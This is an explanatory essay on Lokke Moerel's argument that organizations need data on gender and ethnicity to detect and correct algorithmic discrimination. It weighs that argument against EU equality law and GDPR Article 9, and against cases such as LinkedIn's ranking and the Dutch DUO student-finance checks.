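# Lokke Moerel on algorithmic discrimination and the data needed to correct bias

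## How do algorithms discriminate, and when does EU law let an organization record ethnicity?

Algorithmic discrimination is the unequal treatment of groups of people by software that scores, ranks or selects them. The Dutch lawyer Lokke Moerel is professor of global ICT law at Tilburg University and senior of counsel at the law firm Morrison Foerster, according to the firm's profile page. In a 2018 op-ed for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Moerel argued that algorithms can reduce discrimination, but only if organizations know which people belong to vulnerable groups, and that the taboo on collecting this information must therefore go. The proposal conflicts with EU data protection law, which generally forbids organizations to record ethnicity, religion, disability and similar traits.

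### How a model repeats past decisions

Developers train a machine learning model on records of past cases and their outcomes until its predictions come close to those outcomes. Training does not distinguish between an outcome that reflects what a person did and one that reflects how somebody treated that person.

Moerel's example is crime prediction software in the United States. Police stopped and searched ethnic minorities more often than other people. More searches led to more convictions, and a model trained on the convictions then gave members of those minorities higher risk scores. In a hypothetical case, two groups of 1,000 people each include 50 who carry something illegal. Police search 100 people at random in the first group and 300 in the second, and find about 5 and 15 offenders. The records then show three times as many offenders in the second group, although the true rates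 are equal, and a model that fits the records well will reproduce that difference. Improving the fit does not help, because the developers measure fit against the same records. If the police then use the scores to choose whom to search, next year's records will be biased in the same direction.

The same thing can happen in hiring. If personnel staff have discriminated against women for years without anyone noticing, a model trained on their decisions may do the same. Amazon reportedly had this problem with a recruitment system and abandoned the system before using it for real decisions. Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, legal scholars at Radboud University, describe the case in a 2023 article that is also a chapter of van Bekkum's doctoral thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

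Moerel goes further and attributes discrimination by self-learning algorithms to biased data, not to an error in the algorithm. This is too simple, because according to the Radboud article, discriminatory input data is only one of the main sources, and others include design decisions and the context of use. Even in the policing example, somebody chose to predict convictions and to treat them as a measure of crime. Data can also lead to discrimination without recording unfair past decisions. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), the Dutch version of the article, gives the example of a face recognition system that may work badly on people with darker skin because its developers used photographs of white people.

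### Direct and indirect discrimination

Suppose an employer receives thousands of application letters, half of them from people with an immigrant background. A hiring tool picks the fifty best on features such as school and courses, and none comes from an applicant with an immigrant background. If background had nothing to do with the selection, the odds of that result would be about one in 2^50, or one in a quadrillion. Anyone who knew the applicants' backgrounds would investigate at once, but the employer, who wants to find out whether the tool rejects applicants of one ethnicity, does not know them.

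The law that applies to the tool's decisions is the Racial Equality Directive, formally the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000). It covers selection criteria and recruitment conditions in both the public and the private sector, and it forbids two things:

- Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. A tool with a rule that marks down applicants of one ethnicity would do this. The exceptions are narrow; a theatre may look for a black actor to play Othello.
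- Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if it has an objective justification: a legitimate aim, and means that are appropriate and necessary to reach it.

The employer's tool would probably fall under indirect discrimination. Schools and courses look neutral, but they can correlate with ethnicity and so act as proxies, features that stand in for group membership. Finding capable staff is surely a legitimate aim, so a court would more likely focus on whether the employer needs to consider an applicant's school to find them.

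Intent does not matter for either kind of discrimination, so an employer is liable even if it never realized what its tool was doing. *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2026), presented at a training day for lawyers in Utrecht, gives an example in which the harm seems to have been unintended. The Princeton Review, an American test-preparation company, set the price of an online tutoring package by postcode, from $6,600 to $8,400. The news organization ProPublica found in 2015 that Asians were almost twice as likely as other people to get a higher price. Under the EU test, the practice is neutral on its face but harms an ethnic group, so the company would need to justify it. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks a judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim, but whether the price differences are proportionate depends on factors such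 as the product and the size of the gap.

Under the directive, a person who feels wronged must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was no breach. National rules may allow statistics as evidence, but statistics on ethnicity exist only if somebody has recorded it. Without them, both the rejected applicant and the employer will struggle to prove their case.

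### The ban in Article 9 and its exceptions

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, also called sensitive data. These are data on health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and any data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. Because the ban covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, an employer may not ask applicants for their ethnicity or infer it from, say, their surnames.

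The ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination. A 1973 Council of Europe resolution advised against recording information that might lead to unfair discrimination. An organization that does not know a trait cannot act on it, and *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), a paper on monitoring automated systems, describes a reading of the GDPR as "preventive protection against discrimination" in this sense. This reasoning works well against an official who looks up a person's religion in a file, but much less well against discrimination by proxy, which does not require a record of the trait.

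Article 9 lists ten exceptions. Several, such as those for medical care, public health and the internal records of churches and trade unions, have nothing to do with hiring. In van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's analysis, five might apply to testing for bias, but the employer qualifies for almost none of them.

The obvious way to record ethnicity is to ask people for their explicit consent. Consent must be free, and under the GDPR's preamble it is not free if a person cannot refuse without detriment or if there is a clear imbalance between the parties. An applicant may well fear being turned down for the job if they refuse. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national privacy regulators cooperate, considers it problematic for employers to rely on consent from current or future employees. The employer could wait until it has filled the post and then ask the rejected applicants,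 who have less to fear. But it may find the question awkward, and if many people refuse, the sample no longer represents the applicants. The audit also needs the ethnicity of the people the tool selected, and whoever got the job is by then an employee, whose consent is again problematic.

**Employment and social security law.** This exception covers processing that is necessary to carry out obligations under employment law, and employers have a legal obligation not to discriminate. But it applies only to the extent that EU law, national law or a collective agreement under national law authorizes the processing. Dutch law, for instance, lets employers process health data to help sick employees return to work. In 2023 van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no law in the EU that gave similar authority for auditing AI systems. Finland obliges employers to assess equality in their organizations,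 but they could not tell whether the legislator had AI audits in mind. They say little about collective agreements. An agreement that covered such audits might help the employer, but it would still need a basis in national law and appropriate safeguards.

**Legal claims.** An organization may process sensitive data where it needs them to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. According to commentators on the GDPR, there must be an actual claim, or at least signs that one is imminent, so the employer can't use this exception to audit its tool just to avoid being sued. The exception could help once a rejected applicant goes to court, but by then the tool will have been rejecting people for some time.

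Fighting discrimination very likely qualifies as a **substantial public interest**, but an organization can rely on this exception only if an EU or national law provides for it. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and lay down specific safeguards. The United Kingdom passed such a law while it was a member state. The Dutch government announced in 2020 that it intended to allow the processing of sensitive data in specific cases to counter discrimination by algorithms. The EU has since included an exception for correcting bias in the AI Act, which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) classes as a law of this kind.

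The exception for research and statistics also depends on an EU or national law, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found none that allowed organizations to use it for bias tests.

Even if an organization satisfied Article 9, it would also need a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, which applies to all processing of personal data. For a private employer, the most plausible ground is legitimate interest, which requires weighing the organization's interest in using the data against the effects on the people concerned.

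### Lawyers who read the GDPR differently

Some specialists in equality law, among whom van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius name L. Farkas, K. Alidadi, Y. Al-Zubaidi and T. Makkonen, appear to think that data protection law leaves room for collecting sensitive data to fight discrimination. One contribution describes a need to "myth bust" the belief that the law prevents this. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that they looked for a detailed argument that the law allows it and found none, and that the law's exceptions, which lawyers must interpret narrowly, each fail.

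For the hiring case the reply is convincing. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* reaches much the same result: the conditions for processing sensitive data should rarely be met in recruitment, and this may be a problem where detecting discrimination strictly requires such data. There is some support in the history of the GDPR as well. While it was still a draft, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that the text could make explicit that organizations may collect sensitive data to combat discrimination, and the legislator did not take this up. (A request for clarity is not quite an admission that the text forbids the practice, so this counts for less than the wording of the exceptions.)

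The two camps may also have different activities in mind. The equality lawyers write largely about equality data in general, such as national statistics on ethnic groups. Makkonen expects consent to become the most common basis for processing sensitive data, which is plausible for a survey that people can freely decline. Truly anonymous answers fall outside the ban, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in a 2024 article for IAPP. The employer's applicants cannot decline as freely, because they depend on the employer, and their answers cannot be anonymous, because the employer has to match each applicant's ethnicity to the tool's result for that applicant.

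### Protected traits and special categories are different lists

All of this concerns ethnicity. The EU's equality directives protect six traits, but only four of them are also special categories under Article 9 of the GDPR. Article 9 also covers some data that the directives do not mention.

| Trait or type of data | Protected by the EU equality directives | Special category under Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
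| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Political opinions | No | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Genetic data, and biometric data for identification | No | Yes |

An ordinary entry in a personnel file, such as "female" or "born in 1980", would not normally count as health, genetic or biometric data, although van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that gender and age sometimes could on a broad reading. So the employer can check whether its tool treats men and women differently without needing an exception from Article 9, even though it cannot find out how the tool treats applicants of Moroccan descent. It still needs a legal ground under Article 6 and must follow the GDPR's other rules, as it does for the rest of the application file.

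Moerel's main examples are about gender. One is an imagined tool for hiring primary school teachers in the Netherlands, where more than 75 percent of them are women. Removing gender from the résumés does not stop the tool from preferring women. The other is LinkedIn's recruitment tool, which collects candidates' gender in order to balance its results. Moerel groups gender with race and religion as "group indicators", data fields that record membership of a group. That is reasonable for the technical argument, but the law treats them differently. Article 9 did not prevent a gender audit in 2018 and does not prevent one now. Moerel also reported that LinkedIn was going to ask candidates for their ethnic background, and in Europe the company would need an exception to do that. It might get one through consent, if candidates could decline without hurting their chances of being found.

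## Why does Moerel say that hiding gender or ethnicity from an algorithm fails?

A common response to a biased hiring tool is to delete gender, ethnicity and similar fields from the data before training. Moerel calls this "blinding", and much of the IAPP op-ed argues that it does not work. The op-ed was published by 19 December 2018, the date of Tilburg University's press entry for it, *IAPP: Top 10 Privacy Perspectives of 2018*, and probably no earlier than that October, when LinkedIn published a blog post on the ranking method Moerel discusses.

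Moerel argues that algorithms always learn from historical data, and that unbiased historical data are virtually impossible to find. Developers therefore remove group indicators, such as gender or ethnicity, from the data. Moerel says this fails because the algorithm soon finds proxies for them. In her view, an organization must instead collect the group indicators and use them to check whether the data reflect unequal treatment of minorities before it can train the algorithm not to rely on group membership.

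Blinding does work for people in some settings. Moerel mentions that orchestras typically select more women when they hold auditions behind a screen. Moerel does not explain in the op-ed why a screen should help a jury but not an algorithm. One likely reason is that a jury can't easily tell a player's gender from the sound, whereas a résumé contains dozens of details, many of which correlate with gender. A model trained on past decisions gives weight to any detail that helps predict them, whether or not it matters for the job.

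### The teacher example with numbers

Moerel's imagined tool for hiring Dutch primary school teachers still favors women after the developers remove gender from the data, because it favors hobbies that are more common among women. The only figure Moerel gives is the share of women among teachers, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose 750 women and 250 men applied for teaching jobs, and the schools hired 60% of the women and 20% of the men. A certain hobby appeared on the résumés of 60% of the women and 20% of the men. Within each gender, the hobby made no difference to the chances of being hired.

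| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Applicants with the hobby | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Hired, with the hobby | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| Hired, without the hobby | 180 | 40 | 220 |

With gender removed, the data shows that the schools hired 56% of the people with the hobby and 44% of the others. The difference exists only because more women have the hobby, but the model has no data on that, so it gives the hobby weight. If it has nothing else to go on and must fill 500 posts, it picks everyone with the hobby. That means 450 women and 50 men, or 60% of the women and 20% of the men, exactly as before. The match is exact because the invented hobby rates equal the hiring rates. With other numbers, the gap could shrink or grow. The rule agrees with the schools' old decisions for only 56% of applicants, so even a weak predictor can carry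 over the whole gap.

Anyone who has the gender column can see the mistake. The schools hired 60% of the women and 20% of the men, whether or not they had the hobby, so the hobby doesn't help predict hiring once gender is held fixed. This supports Moerel's view that developers need the group indicator to find the problem. Leaving the column in would not solve it, however, because the model would then favor women directly. The column also doesn't explain why the schools hired women three times as often, so somebody would still have to investigate that.

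Now suppose that the schools had hired half of the women and half of the men. Of the 500 people with the hobby, they would have hired 225 women and 25 men, which is 50%, the same rate as for people without it. The hobby would then not help predict who was hired, and the model would have no basis for preferring women, even though they would make up 75% of the people hired.

In the op-ed, Moerel attributes the preference for women to the fact that "primary schools employ so many more women than men". But a female majority alone does not bias a model that compares hired with rejected applicants. The hiring rates for men and women must also differ, a condition Moerel's example leaves out.

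The claim does hold for a tool that learns only from the résumés of people who got the job and looks for applicants who resemble them. With equal hiring rates, 50% of the teachers hired have the hobby. In a general population that is half female, with the same hobby rates for each gender, only 40% would have it. The tool would favour the hobby because it is more common among teachers than in the general population. Moerel writes that the algorithm would learn from the résumés "received in the past", which suggests that the data include rejected applicants, but she does not say so outright.

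### Proxies in practice

Ruf and Detyniecki, from the research arm of the insurer AXA, make the same case against blinding in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020). They imagine a system that proposes starting salaries at a company that used to underpay women. Hobbies could reveal an applicant's gender, as could the grammar of a language with gendered nouns and adjectives. In a country where only men do military service, the age at which someone entered university would also be a hint. Ruf and Detyniecki conclude that developers cannot remove enough of these links by hand to guarantee decisions free of discrimination. Their short position paper describes plausible mechanisms but includes no experiment.

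The Dutch newspaper FD (2019) describes a hiring system that had come to treat women as unsuitable. An interim fix failed because the system then selected for words that men often use, such as "execute" and "capture".

LinkedIn's job-matching algorithms had a similar problem. They excluded name, age, gender and race but still referred more men than women for open roles, according to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021). The algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter. John Jersin, a former LinkedIn vice president, explained that men more often apply for jobs beyond their qualifications, while women tend to apply for jobs whose requirements they meet. The system could therefore recommend more senior jobs to men than to equally qualified women. This supports Moerel's point better than the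 teacher example because the proxy was ordinary behaviour on the site, which no one would have thought to delete as a sign of gender.

LinkedIn could discover the gap only because it could tell men from women. Williams, Brooks and Shmargad (2018), in *How Algorithms Discriminate Based on Data They Lack*, argue more generally that organizations which delete or avoid data on sex and race can make discrimination worse by making bias harder to detect. Moerel adds that recruiters can often see an applicant's age, gender and ethnic background. They can therefore discriminate without recording anything, which leaves no data to reveal it. The op-ed applies the same reasoning to the Dutch taboo on registering ethnicity in connection with crime.

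### Adversarial training

Once the bias is visible, Moerel wants developers to remove it through "adversarial training", a term that the op-ed does not explain. In this method a second model tries to guess each person's group from what the first model produces, and the first model incurs a penalty when the guesses are good. In one common form, the developers train the first model to minimize

$$L_{\text{prediction}} - \lambda \, L_{\text{guess}}$$

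where $L_{\text{prediction}}$ is the first model's error in predicting the outcome, $L_{\text{guess}}$ is the second model's error in guessing the group, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The first model does well if it predicts the outcome accurately while leaving the second model in the dark.

In the teacher example, women are 75% of all applicants, but 90% of those the hobby rule selects and 60% of those it rejects. A second model that sees only the decisions can use this difference to better estimate each applicant's gender, so the first model incurs a penalty. The second model loses this advantage when women are 75% of both groups, which happens if the first model selects 375 women and 125 men, or half of each. To do this, the first model has to stop using the hobby and rely on features that do not reveal gender.

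In *If algorithms are so smart, then why do they discriminate?*, Donkers (2021), a professor of marketing research at the Erasmus School of Economics, describes another version, in which the second model predicts gender from one of the first model's internal layers. If it can do so even slightly, the layer still contains information about gender and the penalty applies.

Either way, the developers need to know the gender of the people in the training data to check whether the second model's predictions are correct. They do not need to know the gender of later applicants, since the finished model can score a résumé that does not mention it.

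Donkers notes that the method requires a definition of discrimination that a computer can work with. The teacher example used equal selection rates, which is only one option. Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that even an algorithm required to select equal numbers of men and women can do so in "a billion ways", which may not fit the reason for wanting equal selection. For example, a school could reach the target by picking the extra men at random, which would do little for the men who deserved a job.

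### LinkedIn's ranking by gender

Moerel cites LinkedIn's recruitment tool as an example of a better approach. According to the op-ed, LinkedIn collects candidates' gender, splits the qualified candidates into men and women, divides each group into segments and combines the matching segments, for instance the top five women with the top five men.

LinkedIn's own description differs. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) explains that the target is the gender distribution among the candidates who meet the recruiter's search criteria, which gives equal numbers only if that pool is evenly split. MIT Technology Review made a similar mistake and corrected "even distribution" to "representative distribution" in its article.

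The method fills the list one position at a time. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the qualified pool, the first $k$ results should include at least $p \cdot k$ of its members, rounded down, and at most $p \cdot k$, rounded up. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, its best-scoring remaining candidate gets the next place. Otherwise the place goes to the best-scoring candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum. In a pool of teachers that is 75% female, the first four results would contain three women and one man, and the first twenty would contain fifteen women and five men. Within these limits, the method selects and orders candidates by the model's scores.

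Unlike adversarial training, LinkedIn's method leaves the biased model as it is and corrects the ranking afterwards. Geyik and colleagues chose this partly because bias is harder to remove from the data or during training, where other features encode gender again. The method requires a gender for every candidate each time a recruiter searches. It also takes the qualified pool as given, so if a recruiter's criteria unfairly exclude women, the ranking will reproduce that exclusion.

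LinkedIn, Moerel's main example of collecting a group indicator, seems to have estimated candidates' gender instead. Its system counts candidates by "inferred gender", and LinkedIn states in a report on workplace language that it infers gender from first names.

In a three-week test in 2018, LinkedIn showed the corrected rankings to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters. With the correction, 95% of searches gave representative results, compared with 33% without it. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly.

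An outside audit found a weaker effect. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates and inferred their gender, mostly from first names. In searches for specific positions, women were under-represented among the first 25 results in nearly every case, though the gap had mostly disappeared by about the hundredth result. The shortfall is serious because recruiters start at the top and may never reach the later pages. The published method should keep women within one place of their share at every point in the list, so either the system has changed since 2019 or the auditors saw something different from what LinkedIn balances. They used a cheaper version of the product that hides some candidates, but they repeated the main test on searches where it hid fewer than 1%.

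Moerel also expected LinkedIn to ask candidates about their ethnic background and apply the same principle to it. According to GeekWire, LinkedIn mentioned race and ethnicity only as part of a long-term vision when it launched the gender feature. It later asked members in the United States about them in a voluntary survey, but *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% have provided the information. That is too few for general bias tests, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

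LinkedIn therefore estimates the probability that a member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic categories, mainly from surname and location. One team holds these estimates and another holds the ranking system's scores. The teams exchange only encrypted data, decrypt only the group totals, and delete the individual estimates afterwards. This method measures bias but does not re-rank anyone, so Moerel's prediction only partly came true.

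### The April 2018 guidelines

In April 2018, some months before the op-ed, Moerel had recommended blinding as one possible remedy. She and Marijn Storm, then an associate at her law firm, wrote *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* for the Oxford law faculty's blog. The post deals mainly with an organization's duty to justify automated decisions, but it ends with guidelines for developers that use the same teacher example. A data set of all Dutch primary school teachers, they write, will lead an algorithm to determine that women are better qualified, because women are over-represented in it. This version of the example doesn't depend on a difference in hiring rates, since the data set contains only people who have the job.

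The first remedy the guidelines list is to remove group indicators and "near proxies", such as neighbourhood or job titles like nurse and navy officer. They also suggest blind review of CVs, without names, gender, schools or geographical information.

Other items on the list need group data. One is oversampling, which gives extra weight to an under-represented group. If the schools hired men and women at equal rates and the data contain only the teachers hired, counting each man three times lowers the share with the hobby from 50% to 40%. That matches the general population, so the bias disappears. But oversampling does not help when the bias lies in the hiring decisions. In the original example, with hiring rates of 60% and 20%, counting each male applicant three times would widen the gap in hiring rates between people with and without the hobby from 12 percentage points to about 17.

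Moerel and Storm also propose repairing biased scores. Their example is the SAT, an American university admissions test, which they say is often biased against women. Developers would rank men and women separately, divide each group into bands such as the top 5%, and give both genders the same median score in each band. This is close to LinkedIn's method, and developers can't do it without knowing each test-taker's gender.

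The guidelines and the op-ed conflict about blinding, though less than it first seems. The guidelines list removing group indicators as a way to remove unlawful bias, while Moerel says in the op-ed that removing them does not help if the data are one-sided. But the guidelines also tell developers to remove near proxies and to review the algorithm's results for unequal effects, and developers can hardly review for unequal effects without some information on who belongs to which group. Blind review of CVs by a person is compatible with the op-ed, because Moerel's objection there concerns algorithms.

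The op-ed does not mention the guidelines or explain the difference. Moerel may have changed position, or the two may differ simply because the guidelines are a co-written checklist of options and the op-ed is an opinion piece in favour of one of them.

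## Is collecting sensitive data necessary, sufficient and worth the risk?

In the IAPP op-ed, Moerel calls breaking the taboo on collecting group data "the only way to eliminate future discrimination". This claim would be wrong if someone could find the bias without the organization collecting the data, or if having the data did not lead to fairer decisions. Even if Moerel is right about both, collecting the data might do more harm than good. A Dutch scandal over student grants is a good test of whether organizations need to collect the data themselves.

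### The student finance checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used an algorithm to help decide which of them to check for fraud. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe it as a simple set of rules that gave each student a score from 0 to 180. The score depended only on the student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO staff then went through the list of students and chose whom to visit at home.

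DUO initially said that origin played no role because the algorithm did not include it, according to Erasmus Magazine's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused*. Journalists then asked 32 lawyers about their clients and found that 97% of 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities, DutchNews.nl (2023) reported, though students who hire a lawyer may not be typical. The consultancy PwC later compared migration statistics by postcode, but could conclude only that it was not certain DUO had treated equal cases equally. The government apologized for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before anyone had direct figures on the students' origin. It also announced €61 million in compensation that year.

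The direct figures came in May 2024 from Statistics Netherlands (CBS), the national statistics office, which has data on where residents and their parents were born. DUO supplied its records, and CBS returned counts for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten and without results for groups smaller than ten. DUO therefore never received the origin of any individual student, and neither did Algorithm Audit, the foundation that analysed the counts. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these results for 2014:

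| Group | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the algorithm | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected by staff for a visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating. Staff selected them 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

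The counts also show where the disparity came from. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63% of grant recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities, so education level was a strong proxy for background. The algorithm gave younger students more risk points, but students with a non-European background were older on average, so dropping age from the rules would probably have widened the gap. Staff added to the disparity. Among students the algorithm had rated high risk, they selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggests that work instructions, such as a rule against visiting student houses, may have contributed.

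The case supports Moerel on measurement. The lawyers' files and the postcode figures raised a suspicion, but only data on origin could show how large the disparity was at each step. The case also shows that an organization does not always have to collect the data itself. In the op-ed, Moerel wants group indicators "collected first", whereas DUO used indicators that another public body already had.

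### Testing without a record of each person's ethnicity

An employer that suspects its hiring tool of discrimination cannot do what DUO did. According to Holstege and colleagues, public bodies can sometimes obtain such statistics, but private organizations cannot request them. Even for public bodies, the method has limits. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, notes that CBS data do not include religion or sexual orientation. CBS also publishes nothing about groups of fewer than ten people, so if a tool picks fifty people, many of the ethnic groups among them will be missing from the statistics.

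Where CBS has the data, an outside body can run the whole test. Weerts mentions the Selectiviteitsscan, which researchers at the government's economic policy bureau developed. It lets public organizations test an algorithm through a third party without seeing sensitive data themselves. The legislator could open a similar service to employers, which would be a smaller change than letting every employer keep its own file on ethnicity.

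Holstege and colleagues also tried to find bias in DUO's algorithm without data on students' origin. Their tool groups students with similar features and identifies clusters that the algorithm rates high risk unusually often. One cluster of 35,042 students included many vocational students and many who lived near their parents. The algorithm had rated 50% of this cluster high risk, compared with 3% and 19% of the other two clusters. An estimated 41% of the students in this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other two.

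The tool's result is less impressive than it looks, because the tool used the same three features as the algorithm and so largely recovered the algorithm's own rules. The link with migration background came from the CBS figures. Without them, an auditor would know that the algorithm singled out vocational students, but would have to guess whether this harmed an ethnic group.

Voluntary samples are likely to be skewed, as in LinkedIn's survey of its US members. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected figures got the direction of the bias right, but its size was hard to calibrate. Knowing the direction is enough to start an investigation, but it is much weaker evidence in court, where the size of a disadvantage matters.

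**Synthetic data** are artificial records that imitate real ones. A developer could invent pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the score changes. This would show whether a tool reacts to names, but not whether its preference for certain schools disadvantages an ethnic group, because that depends on who attended those schools. For synthetic résumés to reflect this, the developer needs real data on how ethnicity and schooling are related, which somebody must have collected.

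**Privacy-preserving statistics** reduce what anyone can learn about an individual. Besides encrypting its estimates, LinkedIn randomly changes some of the survey answers before using them. With six categories, it keeps a true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+5}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. Suppose $e^{\varepsilon}=5$, so that half the answers stay the same and each wrong category has a 10% chance. If 40% of respondents belong to a category, about 26% of the changed records will show it: half of the 40%, plus a tenth of the other 60%. An analyst can calculate backwards from 26% to 40% without knowing whether any particular record is true.

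The method shows that an organization can measure bias without keeping a permanent list of its users' ethnicity. It still needs group data, because LinkedIn starts from survey answers and estimates of members' ethnicity. In the EU, Article 9 would apply to both.

### What fairness measures can show in law

Good data are not enough to determine whether an algorithm discriminates. Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the measures that computer scientists use with the legal test, and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. The most common measures compare how often an algorithm selects members of different groups or makes mistakes about them.

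In one of Weerts's examples, a hiring tool selects 60% of men and 33% of women, and the employer explains that the men have more work experience. Among applicants with little experience, the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women. Among those with a lot, it selects 80% of both. These figures imply that half the men but only about 6% of the women have a lot of experience, and this difference accounts for most of the gap. Whether the employer may rely on experience depends on whether the job requires it, which can't be determined from the selection rates.

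Weerts considers such measures useful because the legal test for indirect discrimination also compares groups. But someone has to decide what counts as a disadvantage, which traits to examine, which people are in a comparable situation and how large a difference requires action. The American four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's, does not apply in the Netherlands.

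The choice of groups can change the result. In DUO's figures for 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, so the algorithm looked fair on this measure. But DUO did not know the parents' address for many students born outside Europe, and the algorithm put these students in a separate "unknown" category. Children of non-European migrants were still over-represented among the high-risk students, and staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often.

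Calculating error rates is another problem, because it requires knowing the correct answer for each person. A fraud investigator knows the answer only for people somebody has checked. DUO had outcomes for 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the two years that Holstege and colleagues studied.

In the 2014 table, inspectors found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in the first group mainly to excessive checking. That explains why there were more cases, but not why each visit was more likely to produce one. Staff may have picked stronger cases in this group, inspectors may have judged these students more harshly, or misuse may have been more common. Algorithm Audit could not tell, because the available random sample was too small and it had no way to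 examine bias in the visits themselves.

None of this makes DUO's algorithm lawful. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based the risk factors on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. No fairness measure could have replaced that justification.

Weerts is more sceptical about debiasing than about testing. Most debiasing methods maximize accuracy while limiting the difference between groups, regardless of why the difference exists. A developer can equalize error rates by making more mistakes about the better-off group, which helps nobody. Weerts would rather find the cause. For example, one widely used American algorithm predicted patients' healthcare costs to decide who needed extra care. It gave patients of colour lower scores than equally sick white patients, because less had been spent on their care. Predicting chronic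 conditions instead made the scores less skewed.

This counts against Moerel's claim that adversarial training is the only way to stop past bias from affecting future outcomes. In the healthcare case, the remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted. Group data helped reveal the problem, but fixing it required knowledge of healthcare.

None of Weerts's 14 interviewees used debiasing methods. This is weak evidence about whether the methods work, because the sample is small and some interviewees were reluctant to try them. Weerts's argument about causes is stronger evidence.

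### Testing, training and adjusting the ranking

Moerel treats collecting group indicators as one proposal, but an organization can use the indicators in three ways, which require different data and carry different legal risks.

| Use | Whose group must be known, and to whom | Does a person's group affect that person's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | People in the test, to whoever runs it | No |
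| Training | People in the training data, to the developer | Not directly |
| Adjusting the final ranking | Every current candidate, to the organization | Yes |

Testing is the easiest use of sensitive data to defend under equality law, because it only measures what the algorithm does. An outside body can also hold the data more easily for testing than for other uses.

Once trained, the model does not need anyone's group as an input. According to Weerts, lawyers generally think that leaving protected traits out of the inputs is enough to avoid direct discrimination, although some scholars argue that using certain proxies can also be direct discrimination. The purpose of the training also matters. Making a model more accurate for a group it handles badly is clearly a way to prevent discrimination, but when a developer corrects for inequality in society, prevention is much harder to distinguish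 from preferential treatment.

Adjusting the ranking makes a person's group part of the decision, as in LinkedIn's ranking by gender. If a man scores slightly higher than a woman, but the next place goes to her because women are about to fall below their minimum share, he loses the place because of his gender. A tool that sets a lower passing score for one group also makes group part of the decision. College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, the human rights institute's summary of the Weerts study, treats using gender as a variable in an algorithm as direct discrimination unless a statutory exception applies.

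The relevant exception is positive action, which allows an organization to favour a disadvantaged group under strict conditions. The Dutch General Equal Treatment Act permits a specific measure that gives women or members of an ethnic or cultural minority a privileged position. The measure must aim to remove or reduce actual disadvantages connected with sex or race, and it must be reasonably proportionate to that aim.

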